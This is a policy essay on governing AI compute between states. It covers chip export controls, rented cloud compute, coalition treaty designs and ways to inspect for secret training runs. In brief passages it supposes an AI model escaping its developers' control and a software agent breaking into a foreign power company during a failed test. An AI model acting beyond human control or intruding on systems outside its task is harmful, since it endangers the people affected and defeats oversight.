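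The United States has had trouble enforcing its own chip export controls. In November 2026, Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third he had authorised that year, according to Business Today. His commerce secretary, whose department runs the controls, reportedly opposed the crackdown.

### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad is harder to measure than smuggling them because the chips never enter China. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* podcast in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was one of the largest customers of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Meta had roughly that much capacity worldwide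 at the start of 2024.

The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Four quarters of direct sales to China at the latest rate would bring in less than $10 billion. The forecast is uncertain and may include lost sales unrelated to Chinese tenants, but the comparison suggests that Chinese companies were getting more new American compute by renting than by buying.

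A coalition could withdraw rented compute more easily than chips it had sold, because a data centre's owner can close a customer's account within minutes. But the owner needs to know who the customer is, and a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a broker. The November rule therefore requires checks on who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. These checks depend on the data centres' own records. Governments could make the checks more reliable by collecting their own information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

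### Chips made in China

Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1 per cent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, mainly because Nvidia's output is growing fast. One of Huawei's AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

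Making more chips would not solve all of Huawei's problems. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that for at least a few years, Chinese developers will continue to prefer training on Western chips when they can get them. When they cannot, they can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

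However, Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Its share of world output could still be falling, but Chinese customers are paying for the experience and research it needs to improve.

These forecasts depend on the controls staying in place. Huawei's output could be much higher than Epoch AI expects if the company obtained large quantities of South Korean or American memory, legally or otherwise.

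### When the same model needs less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. CNAS, citing a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, reports that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years.

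The result is sensitive to the rate. The last column below assumes H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10²³ | 260 |

At the threefold rate, the run would fit within about three and a half years on the 750 H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without triggering the November rule. Inspectors would then have to watch sites with a few hundred chips rather than tens of thousands, and there are many more of these smaller sites.

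The eight-month estimate, from Ho and colleagues, also predates the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Later evidence suggests that efficiency is still improving but does not give a comparable rate. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful data selection. A model with fewer parameters usually takes less compute to train, but the size of the reduction also depends on how much data its developers use, and a few benchmarks do not measure everything a model can do.

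The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about equally well. Many people believe DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's work, perhaps by training on o1's outputs, a technique called distillation. If so, R1 is weaker evidence that anyone could have built such a model independently with fewer chips. But copying would still weaken export controls, because a follower that can copy a leader's results needs less compute than the leader did.

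Better methods also help the leaders, who can use the savings to train more capable models, run more experiments and serve more users. CNAS therefore still expects the country with the most compute to keep an advantage. If states fear a rival's lead, control over chips can stay useful for as long as the controlling states have many more of them. But if they fear a particular capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the same controls only delay others from training a model that has it, unless the threshold keeps falling.

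A crude calculation gives an estimate of the delay. Going by Epoch AI's shares, the United States has about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. If the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold each year and each FLOP becomes three times as useful over the same period, a country with a constant share of that compute can do about ten times as much with it each year. China would then reach the present American level in roughly ten months. If it could get no more chips and relied on better methods alone, it would take about 22 months.

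Both figures assume that new methods spread to China immediately, and they compare national totals, although no country devotes its total to a single model. By the time China caught up with today's level, the United States would also have advanced further. A delay of one or two years may still help a coalition that has discovered a violation and needs time to respond, but the coalition could not rely on it for a decade.

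### What refusing costs

China can also refuse to export minerals. It produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It was also the leading producer of germanium metal. Manufacturers use gallium, germanium and antimony in products ranging from semiconductors to military equipment.

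In December 2024, the same month the United States extended its controls to HBM, China banned exports of those three materials to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China put controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial and military uses. It widened those controls considerably in October, and at the end of that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the ban and the October controls, and the United States suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

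China's controls helped pressure Washington into backing down, according to The Straits Times. A US government that threatened to cut off China's chips to enforce an AI agreement would have to expect the same response, and companies in the other member states would suffer too.

China has sometimes held back from using this power. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the day after BIS announced the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later, China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports, but only until 27 January 2027. The pause on the wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*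 (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remain in place. Two-month extensions let Beijing maintain the threat at little cost to its own exporters.

China's supply of these materials is also replaceable in the long run. Other countries could produce more gallium if they were willing to pay for it. Reducing dependence on China is one purpose of Pax Silica, an American-led group of states concerned with AI supply chains. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China's leverage could last through much of the period when American chip controls are most useful.

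Lost sales are currently a smaller problem. The $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the November rule would not reduce the company's revenue because customers elsewhere were already waiting for its newest chips. If she was right, Nvidia can sell elsewhere any chips it does not sell to China or to data centres with Chinese tenants.

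This leverage depends on a shortage of chips. If demand for AI weakened, each refused sale would cost chipmakers revenue they could not easily replace, and they would press their governments harder to relax the rules. Even during the shortage, Trump approved the H200 sales after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. A coalition that planned to withhold chips for many years would therefore have to expect its own companies to oppose it at times.

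### Do controls delay rivals or help them?

Supporters of export controls point to how far China trails the United States in chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its restrictions. He was responding to the decision to allow H200 sales to China. Epoch AI's later figures on Huawei's output and memory shortage support him. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, although he was defending his own government's policy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

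Critics reply that a country cut off from American chips has a strong incentive to build its own. Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. CNAS supports controls but warns that relying on them too heavily could alienate allies and encourage supply chains outside American control. China has set aside close to $100 billion for its chip industry through a state investment fund.

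The two arguments apply to different controls. A ban on selling finished AI chips gives Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost to Nvidia, while limits on equipment and memory restrict how many chips Huawei can make for them. So far the second effect seems stronger, since Huawei's revenue is rising but its output remains tiny next to Nvidia's. Selling finished chips while restricting equipment and memory would in theory reduce both demand for substitutes and the means of making them. The United States came close to this policy when it licensed the H200.

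Beijing's refusal to let in most of the chips was a setback for that policy, because China kept pursuing substitutes even when the United States was willing to sell. But the offer came after three years of controls and was for an older chip. By then China had good reason to think Washington might change its mind again, as it did within a year. The episode therefore does not show whether China would have invested less in its own chips if the United States had never restricted sales.

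Countries other than China have fewer alternatives. Huawei cannot make enough AI chips for its home market, so it probably has few to spare for Brazil or Malaysia. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, this leverage over third countries could last until about 2030, but it may weaken sooner if governments stop trusting the supplier. CNAS reports that even close American allies have called for AI compute that does not depend on the United States. A government deciding whether to accept rules in return for chips would also remember that Washington abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months.

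## How would a coalition of compute-holding states make and enforce rules?

A coalition that controls chips must still decide what its members owe one another, who checks that they comply, and what happens to a member that cheats. Three proposals from 2023 and 2024 address these questions in some detail. All three would give states access to advanced chips in return for regulating AI at home, but they differ on when a state would lose that access.

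### Three proposals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a pact, led by the United States and its democratic allies, with three commitments. Members would regulate the most capable AI systems on their territory, share the benefits of safe systems with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulation, and controls on exports of chips and cloud computing would stop outsiders from undercutting members that regulate.

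Members would negotiate safety standards, an intergovernmental body would publish them, and each member would write them into its own law. The standards would cover only models that could contribute to a catastrophe. The body's experts would inspect members, members would review each other, and the most influential members would also use their intelligence services and diplomats. A member that did not meet the standards would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models. O'Keefe does not say how members would vote on expulsion.

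Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not been found compliant with the agency's standards. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material in a similar way. A state would therefore have to be found compliant before it could buy the chips, whereas a member of O'Keefe's pact would keep its access until the other members expelled it.

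Belfield expects the agreement to develop in four phases over years or decades. Exporting states would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The states would then add records of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits, and later require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase.

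*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries instead of individual companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the agreed standards in law and be able to enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states. In one version, countries would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The two limits roughly match, since a thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

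Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Every certified country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law, so they would apply automatically to any state that lost its certificate, and governments that wanted to spare that state would have to organise to do so. This is a good answer to the free-rider problem among chip-making countries, but it is brittle, because the departure of one major market could lead others to leave. A government that disliked the result could also still grant exemptions or repeal its law.

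| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | The United States and democratic allies at first, then most states willing to accept the terms | States that make advanced chips or the equipment for them, then states that meet the agency's standards | Possibly a small founding group, then any country that earns a certificate |
| **Rule** | Regulate dangerous models, share benefits, restrict exports to non-members | No large sales of the most advanced chips to states not found compliant | Regulate civilian AI to a common standard, restrict trade with uncertified countries |
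| **Who checks** | International experts, other members and national intelligence services | The agency, through remote monitoring and eventually inspections | The organisation checks countries, and national regulators check companies |
| **Penalty** | Expulsion and loss of chips and models | No more large chip purchases | Loss of export markets for AI products, and possibly of chips |
| **Route of entry** | Accept all three commitments | Adopt the standards and pass the agency's checks | Pass the laws, show they work and obtain a certificate |

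In all three proposals, national governments would do the refusing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explicitly assigns rules and quotas to an international council and the decision to grant or deny each licence to national agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative in which chip exports to listed countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority. The first arrangement would be quicker to set up because national agencies already exist, but each agency could favour its own government's friends. An international authority would be harder to influence in this way, but it would require the United States to give up a power that it uses in its own negotiations.

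### A suspected training run

Suppose a member has promised to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and submit a safety assessment. It owns 20,000 H100s in one data centre and says they run finished models for local businesses. If used for training at 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips could reach the threshold in about two weeks.

An inspector might notice that a site's power use has been high and almost flat for a month, although the businesses using it should need less computing at night. Large training runs use power this way, but so do climate models and other scientific computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

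Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity as well as power can do better. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But suppose only one job in a hundred is an undeclared training run, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 secret runs and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work. This evidence would justify a site visit but would be too weak to justify a penalty.

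At the site, inspectors would count the chips, check whether anyone had tampered with monitoring equipment, and ask the operator to account for how the chips had been used. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen racks, to protect trade secrets. Inspectors might find records of the run or hear about it from an employee. If someone had deleted the records, that would be suspicious but wouldn't prove how large the run was.

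The members would then have to decide whether the state had broken its promise. Belfield, like O'Keefe, gives no voting rule for this. Trager and colleagues list several ways to give powerful states more influence over an international body, including weighted votes, permanent seats on its board and consensus. Consensus would let the accused state, or a single ally, block the finding. A coalition could avoid this by excluding the accused from the vote and requiring the agreement of, say, two thirds of the rest. Letting the inspectorate suspend a certificate unless a majority of members overruled it might work better, since delay would then no longer favour a state that had cheated.

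Once the members found that a state had broken the rules, exporters would stop shipping it chips and cloud companies would close its accounts. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the state would also lose access to other members' advanced models, and under Trager and colleagues' proposal, its companies could lose foreign customers for their AI products. The state would lose its cloud accounts and access to hosted models almost at once, but the other losses would take months or years to hurt it.

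However, the 20,000 chips could finish the secret run, and they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 145 days. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, but the old chips can still train a dangerous model.

Refusing to supply spare parts would not help much. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, where operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the state would lose about 90 of its 20,000 chips a year. Older chips may fail more often, but probably not often enough to matter in a dispute over a single run.

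Chips that needed regular permission to operate would give the coalition more control. Ansari describes a design in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The state's 20,000 chips would then do the work of 200, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four years instead of two weeks. No such system is ready, and many governments would refuse to buy chips that a single foreign power could disable.

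Belfield would let the members reassess a state that returned to compliance. The state could declare the run, let outsiders test the model, account for all its chips and pay for closer monitoring. The model would be a bigger problem, because nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of the weights. If members readmitted the state quickly, it would have gained a model and suffered only a short interruption in chip supplies, but if they waited for proof that the weights were gone, it would have no reason to cooperate.

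Restoring access in stages might be a reasonable compromise. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how the United States did something like this with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. A government letter required a licence before any foreigner could use either model. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model, and on 1 July international users regained access to the more widely used one, with tighter safeguards. However, the restriction applied to foreigners in general, not to a state that had broken a promise, and restoring a hosted service is much easier than negotiating a new inspection regime.

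### What inspectors can check

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring compute, verifying claims about it and enforcing limits on it. The ratings run from "currently deployable" to "speculative". They reflect one author's reading of published work, so secret or commercial projects could be further along. The table gives the ratings for the methods that matter most in the example.

| Method | What it could show | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
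|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Currently deployable | Needs many staff and cannot watch continuously |
| Power records | That a site is doing a lot of computing | Currently deployable, for rough detection | Cannot identify AI training by itself |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Misses smuggled chips and false reports |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Near-term | Cannot see chips that are switched off or in transit |
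| On-chip metering | How many calculations a chip has done | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | That a declared run produced a particular model | Requires research and development | No practical system for the largest runs |

Ansari finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least mature. The methods that are ready mostly show where chips are and how heavily they are used, not what they are computing.

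Even counting chips is hard, because inspectors can be shown fakes. US prosecutors charged three men in 2026 with conspiring to smuggle servers made by the American company Super Micro to China. According to the indictment, they shipped the real servers away, then prepared for an inspection by filling a site with non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identities of the people they meet and test that the equipment works. Ideally, inspectors would also verify the identity of a sample of chips using the cryptographic keys built into them.

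Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors instead pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a tenth of the chips had gone missing, a request for 29 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent had gone missing, inspectors would need to request about 300 for the same chance. The method needs a reliable registry and staff who can recognise a fake. It also would not catch the state in the example, because its chips are all where they should be.

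Location checks estimate a chip's distance from a server in a known place by timing its reply to a message. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds. A faster reply would show that the chip was closer. Real networks are slower than this limit because cables bend and equipment adds delays. If an inspector allows for ordinary delays, a cheat with an unusually direct line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who gained control of the server could also falsify the measurement.

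These checks are close to practical use. Researchers have tried a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia says it is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is small next to the industry's profits. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

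A meter on the chip would address the training limit more directly. H100s already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites estimates that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, secure meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chipmaking would let a few governments require them, and Ansari thinks it could erode by about 2032 or last until about 2036. Both sets of dates are rough, but they leave little time to spare.

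For a proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during the run, along with a record of the data used. An inspector could then repeat a few short stretches of training and check that each leads from one saved copy to the next. To protect the weights, the two sides might do this on a separate cluster they both trust. The proof covers only runs that the developer declares, so to rule out a secret run, inspectors would also have to check that declared work accounts for all of the chips' time.

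A government could also divide a secret training run among several sites. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest ones. If it does, inspectors would have to compare records from many data centres, because each site might look harmless on its own. The IAEA had a related problem in Iraq, where its inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

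The equipment does not have to be tamper-proof. Ansari expects that a state with specialised laboratories could open and alter individual chips, but would find it too expensive to alter thousands. Monitoring devices could therefore be designed to leave evidence of tampering, as many nuclear safeguards are. A coalition could treat tampering itself as a violation, like a refusal to admit inspectors.

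Someone also has to check compliance, and BIS, the US agency that enforces chip controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully meet its needs. They want BIS to accredit private auditors to share the work. O'Keefe worries that arms control bodies tend to be short of money, and a coalition's inspectorate would probably be too.

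### Benefits that a state can keep

O'Keefe would offer states other benefits besides continued access to chips. These could include subsidised use of advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for officials and engineers, and cash. Countries that expect to receive the benefits would help design them from the start. This is sensible because, as O'Keefe acknowledges, many people in developing countries feel the IAEA's programmes have not lived up to their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

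Benefits can also undermine the agreement, because a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with both. A benefit gives a state a reason to stay only if the state would lose it by leaving. Cash and training may persuade a state to join, but they give it no reason to stay once the cash is spent and the engineers are trained.

| Benefit | What a state keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|
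| Use of a model hosted in another member state | Past results, but no further access |
| Reserved capacity in a data centre abroad | Past results, but no further computing |
| Chips delivered to its territory | The chips, for as long as they last |
| Model weights | The model, which it can copy |
| Cash and training | Almost everything already received |

Hosted services are therefore safest for the coalition. They are less attractive to the recipient, because a hospital that relies on a model hosted abroad could lose access to it in a dispute over a training run the hospital knew nothing about. A government that wants independence will prefer chips in its own country, which give the coalition less control.

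Chips that could run finished models but not train new ones would ease this conflict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers building such chips or modifying existing ones. Some companies already sell chips designed mainly for running models, but buyers could probably adapt them for training. Until engineers can prevent that, a coalition could deliver chips in small batches and make each delivery depend on the result of the last inspection. A recipient could still leave and keep the chips it had, but no single delivery would be large enough to make leaving especially attractive.

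### Chips are not uranium

O'Keefe's bargain depends on chips being to AI what highly enriched uranium is to nuclear weapons, a comparison he himself doubts. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, but the chips that can train a dangerous model can also help a hospital read scans or a bank detect fraud. In the example, cutting off the state's supply would eventually hurt the local businesses that use the data centre. Other members might hesitate to impose a penalty that falls mostly on people who did nothing wrong.

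Belfield proposes restricting only the most advanced chips, which he estimates make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Phones, cars and ordinary office computers would be unaffected. But the advanced chips also have many harmless uses, which may be worth far more than the small number of chips suggests.

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material because their production is more concentrated. Each item under the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to figures Belfield cites, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. But border guards can detect radiation, and they have no comparable way to detect a chip in a crate. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for limiting who can make chips than for finding chips or policing their use.

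Governments' own projects may be a more serious obstacle. O'Keefe thinks the pact would work best if private companies did most of the development of advanced AI and governments regulated them in good faith. A government that saw AI as vital to its security might regulate its leading companies lightly or build the systems itself. It would probably be less willing to accept checks on its own work.

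Trager and colleagues leave out AI that a government builds for military or intelligence purposes. They reason that most advanced development is private, that military limits would take longer to negotiate, and that civilian rules could provide useful practice. The exemption makes their proposal easier to accept, but it also gives states an obvious excuse. The state in the example could say that the suspicious run belonged to its intelligence service, and the run might then be exempt. Inspectors could not easily test the claim without seeing the secrets the exemption was meant to protect.

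A coalition could reduce the problem by requiring governments to register their chips but not to disclose what they compute. The registry would record, for example, that a defence ministry held 20,000 chips, but not what they were for. The other members could then work out how large a secret run was possible and refuse to sell more chips if the number grew too high.

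## Which states would have to found it?

A chip registry that covered government projects would achieve little if the governments with the most chips stayed out. Advocates of a coalition disagree about who should start one. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" begins with the United States and its democratic allies, which control most of the chokepoints. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, wants the United States and China to start one together. Others favour middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which have money, expertise or control of part of the supply chain but do not lead in building the largest models.

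### The United States and its allies

A coalition of the United States and its allies could regulate much of the world's AI development, since about 72 per cent of AI compute is in the United States. It could require safety assessments of American models, protect their weights from theft and refuse chips to countries that do not regulate. These steps would make it less likely that someone uses an American model to design a pathogen, or that an American company loses control of a model.

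Such rules would not directly affect Chinese models. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with enough chips can run it, whatever a coalition decides. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not have covered R1 even if China had been a member.

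Strict rules would also shrink the members' lead over China. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Slowing down instead of pausing would shrink the lead more gradually. Suppose the coalition is six months ahead, both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed, and safety rules reduce the members' speed by a quarter. China would then catch up after 24 months, or after 12 if the rules halved the members' speed. Export controls can extend these periods by slowing China too, and the lead would last for as long as they slowed China as much as the rules slowed the members.

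A coalition without China could therefore accept precautions that take weeks, such as testing a model before release, but probably not a halt lasting years. Such precautions may be enough if the main danger is criminals misusing American models. If the danger is that any country's project could produce a system nobody can control, restraining only the coalition's members might just change where such a system is built.

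Allies would also have to trust Washington. The temporary American restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 applied to friendly countries too. At the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if customers' access could be switched off, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Some democracies planned to start building a platform for common standards in the following months, according to cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel*.

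The United States may not think it needs such a platform. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that the US wants little from other countries on AI regulation, because it can regulate the leading companies through its own laws. It does want help with export controls, so some allies have reason to expect something in return. But Leicht, writing before the events of 2026, thought Washington was unwilling to make even fairly small concessions to its allies.

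### A treaty led by two rivals

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team propose halting progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They believe that developers are not on course to make such systems safe and that a system beyond human control would plausibly cause human extinction. They want the halt to last until researchers have solved the safety problem, which could take decades.

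The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states and those that control part of the supply chain could join the council later, and the agreement itself would aim for worldwide participation. Keeping the council small would make the rules easier to change, for example if a threshold proved too high.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and fairly small companies as well as the largest developers.

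At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single unmonitored group of this size could hardly break the ban. But it could perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, which would let someone complete a run that needed approval without inspectors seeing it.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Governments would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, mainly to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Devices built into the chips could later replace some of these in-person checks.

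Limits on chips would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers.

Restrictions on research would probably be the hardest part to enforce. A researcher can try out an idea on a few chips, and nobody can confiscate what a team has learned. Governments would also have to decide which computer science to forbid, and some would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian control, but they think the present course creates more. They also acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead and that inspectors might learn secrets.

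If a two-member council decided by consensus, either member could block a finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues give special weight to each country's own efforts to verify compliance, but a country convinced the other had cheated could do little except resume training.

The United States and China would have more power over other countries. They could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a superintelligence project if they had to. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because a deal that covered only the two of them might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

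Tracking new chips would require Taiwan's help, because TSMC's main factories are there. But Beijing regards the island as part of China and would probably reject a treaty that listed it as a state, while Taiwan would resent inspections that two larger powers had arranged without it. Other international bodies have worked around Taiwan's disputed status. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member. A similar arrangement might let inspectors count the chips leaving TSMC's factories without settling the island's status.

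The two governments might still find it hard to keep the subjects separate. At the November 2026 talks where Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI, Xi also warned that mishandling Taiwan could cause serious turbulence in relations, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin* (2026).

### Would a common threat unite them?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a wartime coalition. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it. The essay distinguishes these coalitions, which try to defeat a threat that already exists, from standing alliances such as NATO, which try to deter an attack. MIRI doubts that deterrence would work against people who believe winning the race would bring them unlimited wealth and power, so its coalition would have to make building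 superintelligence impossible.

The comparison explains why rivals might make large sacrifices without trusting each other. It is weaker as evidence that the United States and China will do so, because MIRI's list leaves out rivals who faced a common danger and stayed apart. Coalitions can also form late, and a superintelligent system might not leave states time to change sides. In MIRI's best-known example, the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in 1941.

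MIRI acknowledges that the threat from superintelligence is less clear than that of an invading army and does not come from a hostile state, but it expects the danger to become more obvious. In its scenario, one of the two governments is fairly sure that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. The plan therefore depends on at least one government greatly changing its view.

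The coalition might also not last long enough. The longest-lived coalition on MIRI's list, between China's Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years before they resumed their civil war. A halt on superintelligence might have to last several decades, during which each government would change leaders and might come to doubt the danger because nothing had happened.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

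The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and promised to create a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

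A channel for reporting incidents could be valuable even between governments that accept no limits. Suppose an American company's software agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong. Washington could quickly tell Beijing that this was an accident and explain how to stop the agent, which might prevent retaliation. Neither side would need inspectors, although Beijing would have to believe the explanation.

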